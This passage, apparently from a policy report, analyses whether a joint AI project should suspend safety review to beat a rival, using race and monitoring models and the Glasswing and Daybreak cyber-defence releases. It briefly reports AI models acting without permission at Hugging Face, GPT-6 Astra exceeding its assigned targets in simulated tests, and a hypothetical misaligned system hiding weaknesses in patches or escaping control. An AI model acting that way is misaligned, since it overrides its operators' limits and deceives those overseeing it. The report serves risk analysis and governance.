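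These cases are famous because the errors were so large, so the partners cannot use them to estimate how often warnings are false. But they show that a range for q should allow for a bad surprise. Suppose a partner thinks q is probably 0.1, but gives a 20% chance to a surprise like the Soviet test, in which case q would be 0.9. The average is 0.26, below the 0.38 at which hurrying becomes better in the middle case, so this partner should wait. The chance of a surprise would have to reach about 35% to change the vote.

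### How long a secret advance would take

The partners can also estimate q from how far behind the rival is. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development, and calculates how long the leading country has to respond if the other secretly continues.

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it gains less from these as the gap closes. Gan takes the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings. The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. A follower that starts after a year of the pause could catch up in 8.6 months, and one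 that starts after two years could do so in 5.7.

Gan's critical window is the shortest response time at which the agreement can still hold, and in the main example it is 6.89 months. It depends on how much monitoring the countries need and how much they will pay for. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would detect a secret programme, in findings per month, and w the response time in months. The chance of detecting the programme in time is then

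1 − e^(−mw)

A country that cheats without an answer ends up 2.2 units better off than in an open race, whereas one that cooperates ends up 1.5 better off. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once m reaches ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, and each unit of m costs 27, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The two limits meet when

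w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to this level after 18.9 months of the pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. Doubling it lengthens the window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower ever needs to catch up, so the agreement could not start. Gan also assumes that the leader can restart immediately and that every finding is true, although false alarms could make an agreement harder to sustain.

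The catch-up times are more useful than the critical window for a vote on suspension. Even with equal computing power, a rival six months behind would need about 4.4 months to catch up, so the leading project could stop for a 90-day review and still be ahead. A lead of a few weeks would be too short for that. The partners should ask how many months behind the rival is and how much computing power it has. They should also ask whether it could do serious harm with a model weaker than theirs, because then it would not need to catch up first.

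Gan's example also shows that a little monitoring may be enough to deter a rival but would give the partners poor information. At the start of the pause, it would have only a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time. If the services in the false-alarm example had that detection rate instead of 90%, hearing no warning would lower the chance that the rival is close from 10% to only 8.6%, rather than to 1.4%.

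### How careless the rival is

Williams and colleagues give several reasons why a company that compares its safeguards with a competitor's is likely to underestimate the competitor's. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and watching a finished model may not reveal what they did before releasing it. Two quite different training methods can work equally well. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to be able to measure anyone else's. Bias may add to the error, because a company under competitive pressure can easily overrate its own precautions and underrate its competitor's.

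An error about closeness matters more to the partners than an error about carelessness. In the middle case, overestimating closeness (q) by ten percentage points raises the break-even risk by 5.3 points, about two and a half times as much as the same error in carelessness (r).

If the rival uses similar methods, the partners can start by setting r equal to h and then adjust it for what they know about the rival's tests. If the rival's testing proved as careful as the project's full review, r would be 5% instead of 40%, and the break-even risk would fall from 20.9% to 13.6%. Of those 13.6 points, 8.6 would come from the harm the partners expect if the rival succeeds.

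There is some reason to raise r for a rival that is very close. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They argue that whoever is willing to neglect safety may develop AGI first. In the formula, r applies to a rival that deploys before the project's review ends, and such a rival has quite possibly skipped tests of its own.

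The partners may be able to lower r as well as estimate it. Companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluating their models, and Williams and colleagues think this could help with comparisons. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If sharing safety research cut r from 40% to 20% in the middle case, the break-even risk would fall to 16.7%.

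### Whether a second dangerous system adds to the total

Even if the partners are right that the rival is close and careless, their own system could still add considerable risk. The argument that it would add little is most plausible for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model with weak safeguards may seem to make no difference. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both together. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

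The argument is weaker still for systems that might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two models could double it. Systems that escaped might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. In the middle case, the project's hurried system has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 40% chance. If both are deployed and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 55%. That chance would be lower if both systems tended to fail for the same reasons, but not below 40%.

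The rival's recklessness therefore doesn't justify the partners being reckless too, unless deploying first would stop the rival. Williams and colleagues add that repeated comparisons with competitors could erode safety standards, even if each company judged the others correctly.

### How harmful the rival's success would be

If the rival's system works as intended, the harm to the partners might range from losing markets and influence for a few years to living under a permanent foreign dictatorship. The partners have to represent this whole range with a single number, v, and they have less evidence for it than for q or r.

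Those who rate v highly usually fear that the outcome would be permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely for the lead, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, given how much such a system could do to coerce and manipulate people. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which, taken literally, implies a v above 1.

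Others doubt that a lead would be decisive. James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. On these views, the rival's success might be a serious setback, but the partners could recover from it and might even share some of the benefits, such as faster economic growth.

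Gan's model implies a high v. It gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for strategic control. A country that would otherwise have half the control would fall from 3 to 1 if the rival took all of it. That loss is two-thirds of what the country would lose in a catastrophe, and the share rises to 80% for a country that would otherwise have full control. But Gan says that no evidence guides these values, so they are better read as an example of what a worried government might believe.

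The table gives the break-even risk in the middle case for a range of views. It first uses a q of 0.3, then a q of 0.1, the value that remained after allowing for false alarms.

| Harm from the rival's success (v) | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harm) | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 (a setback) | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 (the value used so far) | 20.9% | 10.3% |
| 0.67 (Gan's values, control otherwise shared) | 27.5% | 12.5% |
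| 0.8 (Gan's values, control otherwise complete) | 29.9% | 13.3% |
| 1 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 33.5% | 14.5% |

If a hurried deployment carries a 25% risk, the partners should hurry at q = 0.3 if they think the rival's success would be more than about 53% as bad as a catastrophe. At q = 0.1, they should wait even if they think the rival's success would be as bad as a catastrophe. So partners who will never agree about the rival's politics may still agree on the vote if they can establish that the rival is probably not close.

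Much of their disagreement about v will reflect their circumstances. A country that borders the rival, or that the rival has threatened, has more to lose than one on the other side of the world. They may also disagree about the project itself. The formulas count the project's success as no loss, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. A small partner in a project where the United States holds 52% of the votes might take that seriously. If it thinks the project's success would be 20% as bad as a catastrophe, and that the project will eventually deploy unless the rival gets there first, its break-even risk in the middle case falls from 20.9% to 17.8%.

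Rendall and colleagues' "triple risk" consists of being overtaken, losing control of AI, and provoking a war. The formulas leave out war. States have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless, but think one might risk nuclear war if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself. A hurried deployment meant to neutralise the rival could give it such a reason to attack.

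If hurrying added a 5% chance of a war half as bad as a catastrophe, and waiting did not, the expected loss from hurrying would rise by about 2.5 points. That could change which option is better when the two are close. In the middle case with q at 0.4, for example, hurrying is better by only 1.2 points.

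## Whether deploying first would stop the rival

However close and careless the rival is, hurrying makes sense only if deploying first could stop it. The easy, middle and hard cases generously set the chance that it would, s, at 100%. Hurrying looked better than waiting in the middle case with q at 0.5, but this holds only if s is above about 70%.

Partners can estimate s by multiplying three probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the project's system can do the job, a 50% chance that people finish the work before the rival deploys, and a 50% chance that this is enough to neutralise the rival's system. Then s is 20%, and hurrying has an expected loss of 42%. The claim that the project's model is very capable bears only on the first probability, which is probably the least uncertain of the three.

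### What the project's system would have to do

Karnofsky suggests most of the uses in this table. The judgements about trust and timing are rough.

| Use | What the system must do | How far people must trust it | Could it work within weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Find weaknesses and write fixes | Little, if engineers check every fix | Partly |
| Detecting dangerous systems | Search records for signs of them and alert people | Moderately, because it sees private data | Yes, if it already has the data |
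| Obstructing dangerous systems | Block or disable them | Very far, because it attacks computers outside the project | Perhaps |
| Alignment research | Find safer training methods that the rival can use | Moderately, if people can test the methods | Yes, if the rival adopts them |
| Enforcing agreements | Check both sides for secret development | Far, and the rival must trust it too | Only if inspections already exist |
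| Deterring the rival | Produce a large military or economic lead | Very far | Unlikely |

Repairing software closes one route by which a dangerous system could seize computers or copy itself. It also makes escape harder for the project's own system, which lowers h and f as well as the danger from the rival. But it does little against a system that persuades people to help it or designs a biological weapon.

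Detecting a rival's work is very different from obstructing it. If a detection system raises a false alarm, people can investigate before they act. A system that breaks into a rival's data centre has to do on command what OpenAI's models did without permission at Hugging Face, and it has to stay within the targets it was given. GPT-6 Astra often failed to stay within its targets in the AI Security Institute's simulated tests.

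Better alignment methods could make the rival's system less likely to cause a catastrophe, but would not make the rival's success any more welcome. In the middle case, even a perfect method that the rival adopted at once would cut R from 58% to 30%, the same reduction as an s of 48% would give.

A lead large enough to deter might stop the rival's leaders from using an obedient system against the partners, but it cannot deter a system that its operators don't control. If the lead removed only the harm from the rival's success, s would be at most 31% in the middle case. It could be higher if the leaders responded by not deploying at all, but they might instead hurry to deploy before the project's lead grew.

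Using an AI system to enforce an agreement with a rival requires the rival to accept that system. Karnofsky imagines AI projects letting each other's systems monitor them, with the systems designed to share only relevant information. A rival would be foolish to let a competitor's unreviewed system into its data centres, so skipping the review would make this arrangement less likely to work.

### Why the uses that stop a rival need the most trust

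The risk from the project's system depends partly on what people let it do. A model that drafts fixes for engineers to read has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than the same model with authority to attack data centres. Partners should therefore estimate h and s for the same use. Otherwise somebody may defend a suspension by combining the low risk of repairing software with the high s of disabling the rival, when no single deployment has both.

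Karnofsky's plan deals with this by ordering the steps in three phases. In the first, Magma, the imaginary careful company, does not yet have a system that is both extremely powerful and reliably aligned. It works on alignment and its own security, makes deals with other developers to reduce the pressure to race, and shares evidence about the danger. The second phase begins when Magma is confident that it has such a system, while less careful developers still threaten to deploy dangerous ones. Magma waits until this phase to use its system widely to repair software, obstruct dangerous systems and help enforce agreements. In the third phase, the risk of anyone deploying a misaligned system is very low, and the main worries are misuse and struggles for power.

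Partners who suspend the review would attempt the second phase with a system from the first. Karnofsky considers this possible as a last resort, but his reasons for caution apply even to an aligned system. Alignment methods may stop working as systems improve. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a dangerous system could do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times its resources. Reckless developers may also pull ahead. In any of these cases, he would want governments to consider suppressing dangerous AI development, by force or cyberattack if necessary. So s may be well below 1 even after a full review, and hurrying the review cannot raise it.

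The counterargument is that the project doesn't need to trust its system with everything. Karnofsky thinks that some systems could be very easy to align but not very powerful, and that careful developers might start with limited systems that lack ambitious aims. The project can also put such a system to restricted use while the review of wider uses continues.

Let n be the chance that the restricted use causes a catastrophe, and let s now be the chance that this use neutralises the rival's system. If the review carries on meanwhile, the expected loss is

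n + (1 − n)[(1 − s)qR + (1 − q)f]

In the middle case with q at 0.3, waiting without the restricted use has an expected loss of 20.9%. A use with an s of 10% lowers that loss if n is below about 2.2%, and one with an s of 50% lowers it if n is below about 9.9%. The partners can therefore accept roughly one percentage point of added risk for every five points of s. A modest defensive use would easily stay within this limit if people really can keep it narrow.

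### Restricted releases for cyber defence

AI companies began trying something like this in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic believed AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such weaknesses. It did not release the model to the public because adequate safeguards against misuse were not yet ready.

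Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October it had three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The least restricted level is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

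OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced requests, which included bypassing passwords and combining several weaknesses into an attack, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

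Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the release came days after OpenAI said it was delaying the stronger GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and placed it below the company's critical level. Defenders could therefore start using a weaker model while OpenAI finished assessing the stronger one. A joint project could also release a weaker model first, without suspending safety review.

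### What the releases achieved

Defenders did find many weaknesses. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified ones between April and July, and Anthropic's scanning of open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse) found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers have since fixed it.

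They have been much slower to fix the rest. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 or 15 weaknesses. It adds that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true number of weaknesses is at least five times higher, so the backlog could be larger too.

The results for open-source software look worse. A critical analysis by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) covers only open-source software, so it leaves out partners' repairs to their own code. Anthropic also lowered some of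 its totals in November because many findings were duplicates.

The quality of the findings depends on who checks them first. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, confirmed 1,587 of the first 1,752 serious open-source findings they assessed. According to VulnCheck, the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review by two EU cyber bodies in which software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible weaknesses they assessed. These samples differ, so they don't give a single error rate.

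OpenAI released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays reports that the model found at least 81 new weaknesses in the Firefox browser, and that a $1.2 million search of Linux's core code produced patches for 948 potential weaknesses. That is about $1,300 per potential weakness, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a project backed by several governments.

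### What remains unknown

Nobody has shown how many attacks these repairs prevented. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued weaknesses it could attribute to Anthropic. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the weaknesses disclosed in the first half of the year. That suggests human criminals leave most weaknesses alone, but a powerful AI system might not.

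The releases are also poor evidence about unreviewed models. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, and its restrictions mainly addressed who could misuse the model, not whether the model would pursue its own goals. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to keep security work away from the open internet and sensitive systems, review the model's actions, and specify which systems it may access.

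Human checking keeps low the amount of trust that must be placed in AI agents. With the Daybreak tools described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), agents prepare patches, but engineers review and test them before adding them to the software. Human checking also takes most of the time. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

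A project in a hurry would be tempted to let its system install the patches itself. If the system were misaligned, it could then hide a new weakness in software that banks and power stations depend on. The use would still be called "cyber defence", but n would be much closer to h.

### How much repair could finish in time

Patching takes long enough to limit s. Anthropic reported in May that a serious weakness took two weeks to patch on average, and according to the Times Leader editorial, many organisations still normally take 30 to 60 days to deal with critical weaknesses. If these periods run one after the other, the whole process takes 44 to 74 days.

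Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of deploying within 90 days, spread evenly as before. Its chance of deploying is then 16% within 44 days and 25% within 74. Repairs that started on the day of the vote would come too late in more than half of the cases where the rival deploys during the review, so even perfect repairs could not raise s above about 47%.

Some repairs are faster because nobody has to wait for volunteers. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 weaknesses in three weeks. A joint project could ask its member governments to patch their most important systems the same way, though the governments would still have to install the patches everywhere those systems run.

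Defenders also need to know how many weaknesses an attack requires. If an attacker needs only one of ten weaknesses, and defenders have a 90% chance of repairing each, they have only a 35% chance of closing them all. If there are ten possible attacks and each needs three different weaknesses, the same repair rate gives defenders about a 99% chance of stopping all ten. Both figures assume that repairs succeed or fail independently. Real attacks include both kinds, and a more capable rival system may find weaknesses that the project's system missed.

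Repairing software therefore works best if the partners start months before an emergency, using a model that has already passed its review. By the time they vote on a suspension, most of what the repairs could have added to s is lost.

### Making the rival less dangerous without deploying

The partners can also lower q or r while the review continues. The table shows the effects of three such steps in the middle case, where q starts at 0.3. The effect sizes are assumptions.

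| Step | Assumed effect | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.9% |
| Sharing safety methods | r falls from 40% to 20% | 16.7% |
| Showing the rival evidence of danger | q falls from 0.3 to 0.2 | 15.6% |
| Negotiating a mutual halt | An even chance of success, so q falls to 0.15 | 13.0% |

Sharing a safety method could work within weeks if the method already exists and the rival trains its systems in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 5's repair of a stronger model suggests that finding a fix for a familiar problem may take only days. The rival would still have to test the method and might suspect a trick. Some safety methods would also help the rival build a more powerful system, which is why Karnofsky wants developers to share selectively. A method that lowered r but let the rival deploy sooner could leave the partners worse off.

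Evidence of danger can persuade a rival quickly only if the rival can check it. The partners benefit if the rival stops, so the rival has little reason to take their word for it. A test that the rival can run on its own model would be better, because a failure there is hard to dismiss as propaganda. The test should reveal as little as possible about what the project's system can do, because an impressive demonstration could make the rival race harder. This approach would do little to stop a rival that already knows the danger and accepts it.

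A mutual halt could start within days, since OpenAI has already stopped its own training at short notice. Agreeing on how to verify it would normally take much longer. The partners might manage that in weeks if they already had a channel to the rival's leaders and some way to see whether its data centres were training a new model. They could also ask for less, such as a promise from both sides not to deploy for 60 days while each finishes its tests. That would be easier to agree on than a treaty, but whether either side kept the promise would depend on what it expected the other to do.

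Talks with the rival would not need a high chance of success to make waiting as good as hurrying. Suppose the hurried review left a risk of only 15% and deploying first were certain to stop the rival. Hurrying would then beat waiting without talks by about six percentage points. Talks with a 37% chance of keeping the rival from deploying during the review would make waiting as good.

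## How a known exception changes what rivals do

The analysis so far has treated q and r as facts about the rival that the project's own rules could not affect. But the rival can read or guess those rules. If it knows that the partners may drop their safety review once it nears dangerous capability, it has to expect the project to deploy early, and it may cut its own tests to deploy first.

In the middle case, this could leave the partners worse off. If deploying first is certain to stop the rival, hurrying has an expected loss of 25% and waiting 20.9%, so the partners would wait even if their rules allowed an exception. But suppose the exception alarms the rival into hurrying, which raises q from 0.3 to 0.4 and r from 40% to 50%. Waiting then has an expected loss of 29%, so the partners would be right to use the exception and hurry. Their expected loss would be 25%, about four points higher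 than if they had never had the exception.

If the rival would have hurried anyway, the exception helps, because it lets the partners reduce the 29% loss they would face under an exemption to 25%. The possible gain and the possible loss are almost the same size, so in this example the exemption is better if there is at least an even chance that the rival would hurry only if the exception existed. If deploying first has less than about an 80% chance of stopping the rival, the partners would never use the exception, even against a hurrying rival, but its existence could still alarm a rival.

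### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between zero and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
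- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and only its AI matters.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

The last number, e, is the "enmity" between the teams. It corresponds to v, the harm from the rival's success, in the earlier formulas. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can easily win by cutting its precautions when μ is low.

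Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning is just under s − Δ. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). It will therefore let the leader win only if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

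With enmity of 0.3, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of two-thirds, and the chance of disaster is 33%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader halves its safety level and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. An exception for close rivals would let a joint project behave the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risk.

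The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, from the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model, ignorance is always safest because teams that know how the race stands cut their precautions when it is close. A joint project cannot choose ignorance, since it will know roughly what its own AI can do. It can only choose between the last two columns, neither of which is always better. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, sharing capabilities makes the race safer.

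Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team adjusts its safety to the state of the race. Their model can also be applied to a leader that fixes its safety at 0.9 in advance, as it would under an exemption, and a second team that knows this. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.3, the second team wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster is then about 20% instead of 67%. The leader loses the race, but its expected loss falls from 67% to 44%, including the harm from the rival's success. With this lead, fixing safety is better for the leader at any enmity between about 0.15 and 0.85.

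This depends on the rival keeping as much safety as it can while still winning. If the rival took no precautions, the exemption would lead to certain disaster. The project could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, which would still leave at least a 90% chance of disaster.

The model assumes that the winner takes all, which many governments fear, so it has some bearing on a race between states. But it also assumes that any added safety slows a team down and that each team chooses its level of safety only once. A real project could reduce risk in ways that take no extra time, and each side would see some of what the other did and respond. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams, including into joint projects, because having fewer teams reduces the danger in most of the cases they model.

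### When shared danger makes restraint worthwhile

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing developers, soon expressed support. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement on the same subject. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

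In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing what alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed g, where g is less than 1. There is no danger until the leading firm goes above the threshold. Both firms then face a risk of disaster, which may grow the further the leader is above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

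A firm's profits grow at a rate of α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate of β as its rival's capability rises. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both stay on the safety threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they avoid the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

Suppose the safety threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and net profit growth is 10% per period at full speed (α − β = 0.1). Racing gives each firm 10% growth and pacing gives 5%. The firms gain five points of growth from racing, so a disaster rate of 5% per period is enough to cancel the benefit. With a discount rate of r and a disaster rate of λ, the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

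pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

The two are equal when

λ = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The risk of disaster may grow as the firms move further past the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the changing risk.

A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival always races. A firm that slows down alone gives up the growth from its own capability without any relief from its rival's, so slowing is worthwhile only if the danger is larger. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, this cutoff is 0.10. The two cutoffs define three regimes.

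| Effective hazard per period | Stable behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Either firm does better by racing, whatever the other does |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Either racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone |
| Above 0.10 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing | Even against a rival that never slows, a firm gains by staying at the threshold for a while |

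Two racing firms have a 39% chance of a disaster within ten periods at the lower cutoff and a 63% chance at the upper one. When the shared risk is high, firms won't race forever, because a firm that slows down for a time also protects its own future profits, which are worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.04. Partners who fund and share safety research may therefore reduce a rival's reason to race. But if the danger grows in proportion to the firms' distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

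In the middle regime, firms can sustain pacing through a threat, in which both pace until one breaks away and then both race forever. One argument against a firm exemption is that partners who promise never to cut their review seem to give up that threat. But the exemption covers only the review, so they could still respond by adding staff and computing power or by suspending their political vetoes. An exception could also apply only when a rival breaks an agreed limit, which would give the rival a reason to keep the agreement. An exception that applies whenever a rival is close threatens that rival even if it has kept every promise.

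Above the upper cutoff, the firms don't need the threat, because pacing is stable even if each firm paces regardless of what the other does. Such unconditional pacing is much closer to an exemption.

The numbers for a state-backed project would differ from those for a company. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find pacing easier to sustain. Governments ought to care about their citizens' lives. They may also value a military lead more than a company values its market share, which would raise both cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't estimate the hazard or the rewards for either country.

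### Hidden progress and visible restraint

Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide what it has built. In another version of the model, a new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond. In the highest regime, pacing survives any delay. In the middle regime it survives only if the delay is short enough, and in the lowest it fails however short the delay is.

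Small changes in the hazard greatly change the permitted delay. With a discount rate of 15% and the other numbers as before, a constant hazard of 6% per period allows a delay of about two periods. A hazard of 7% allows nearly five, and 9% allows about 14. If the periods are months, two companies that keep new models secret for half a year could sustain pacing at a hazard of 9% but not at 7%.

An exception for close rivals would give a rival another reason to hide its progress, because revealing it may lead the partners to suspend their review and deploy. If the rival hides, the partners may never learn that the condition for suspension has been met, and they would have worse information about q and depend more on indirect warnings.

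Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator such as METR could work inside a company and report on its undeployed models, which would shorten or remove the delay. Each company could then see that the other was keeping to the agreed pace.

Information often makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team chooses its safety level only once, so knowing a rival's capability only tells it how far to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so each can reward restraint and respond to cheating. A joint project might apply both findings by letting an evaluator confirm that the review is still running and that the model is not in use, without publishing details of what the model can do. The evaluator would still have to disclose enough about capability to show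 the rival that the project was not racing in secret.

The rival must also believe that the partners would keep the exemption in a crisis. A company can rewrite its promise alone, as Anthropic did in 2026, but a joint project could make promises harder to rewrite. If repealing the exemption counted as a major decision under Forethought's voting rules, the rival could see that four cautious governments were enough to preserve it. Many vetoes would slow the project down but make this promise easier to believe.

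### What one developer's restraint achieves

Even a credible promise binds only the side that makes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one laboratory achieves by holding back while two competitors remain free to race. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have.

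In Gan's main example, the racing laboratories each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%. The same progress would then take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

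The gap is wide because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of its speed. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory would need a reduction of 8.3 points to justify the same delay, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that requirement.

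If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06% share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. If the laboratory instead cuts its research to 10%, it achieves a similar fraction (30%) of what a common rule at that level would, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 68%.

The 27% figure is a good reason not to treat an exemption as a substitute for an agreement with the rival. But the fall from 75% to 57% is still large, and it happens partly because the competitors slow down too. Gan finds that whether they slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, small steps towards restraint slow the others only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps without winning it. When a project faces a single rival, a small step always slows that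 rival in this model.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and provides for safety controls and audits, but does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories also race faster, spending 75% on capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. A joint project could make the same mistake if it protected its review but rushed the research that comes before it.

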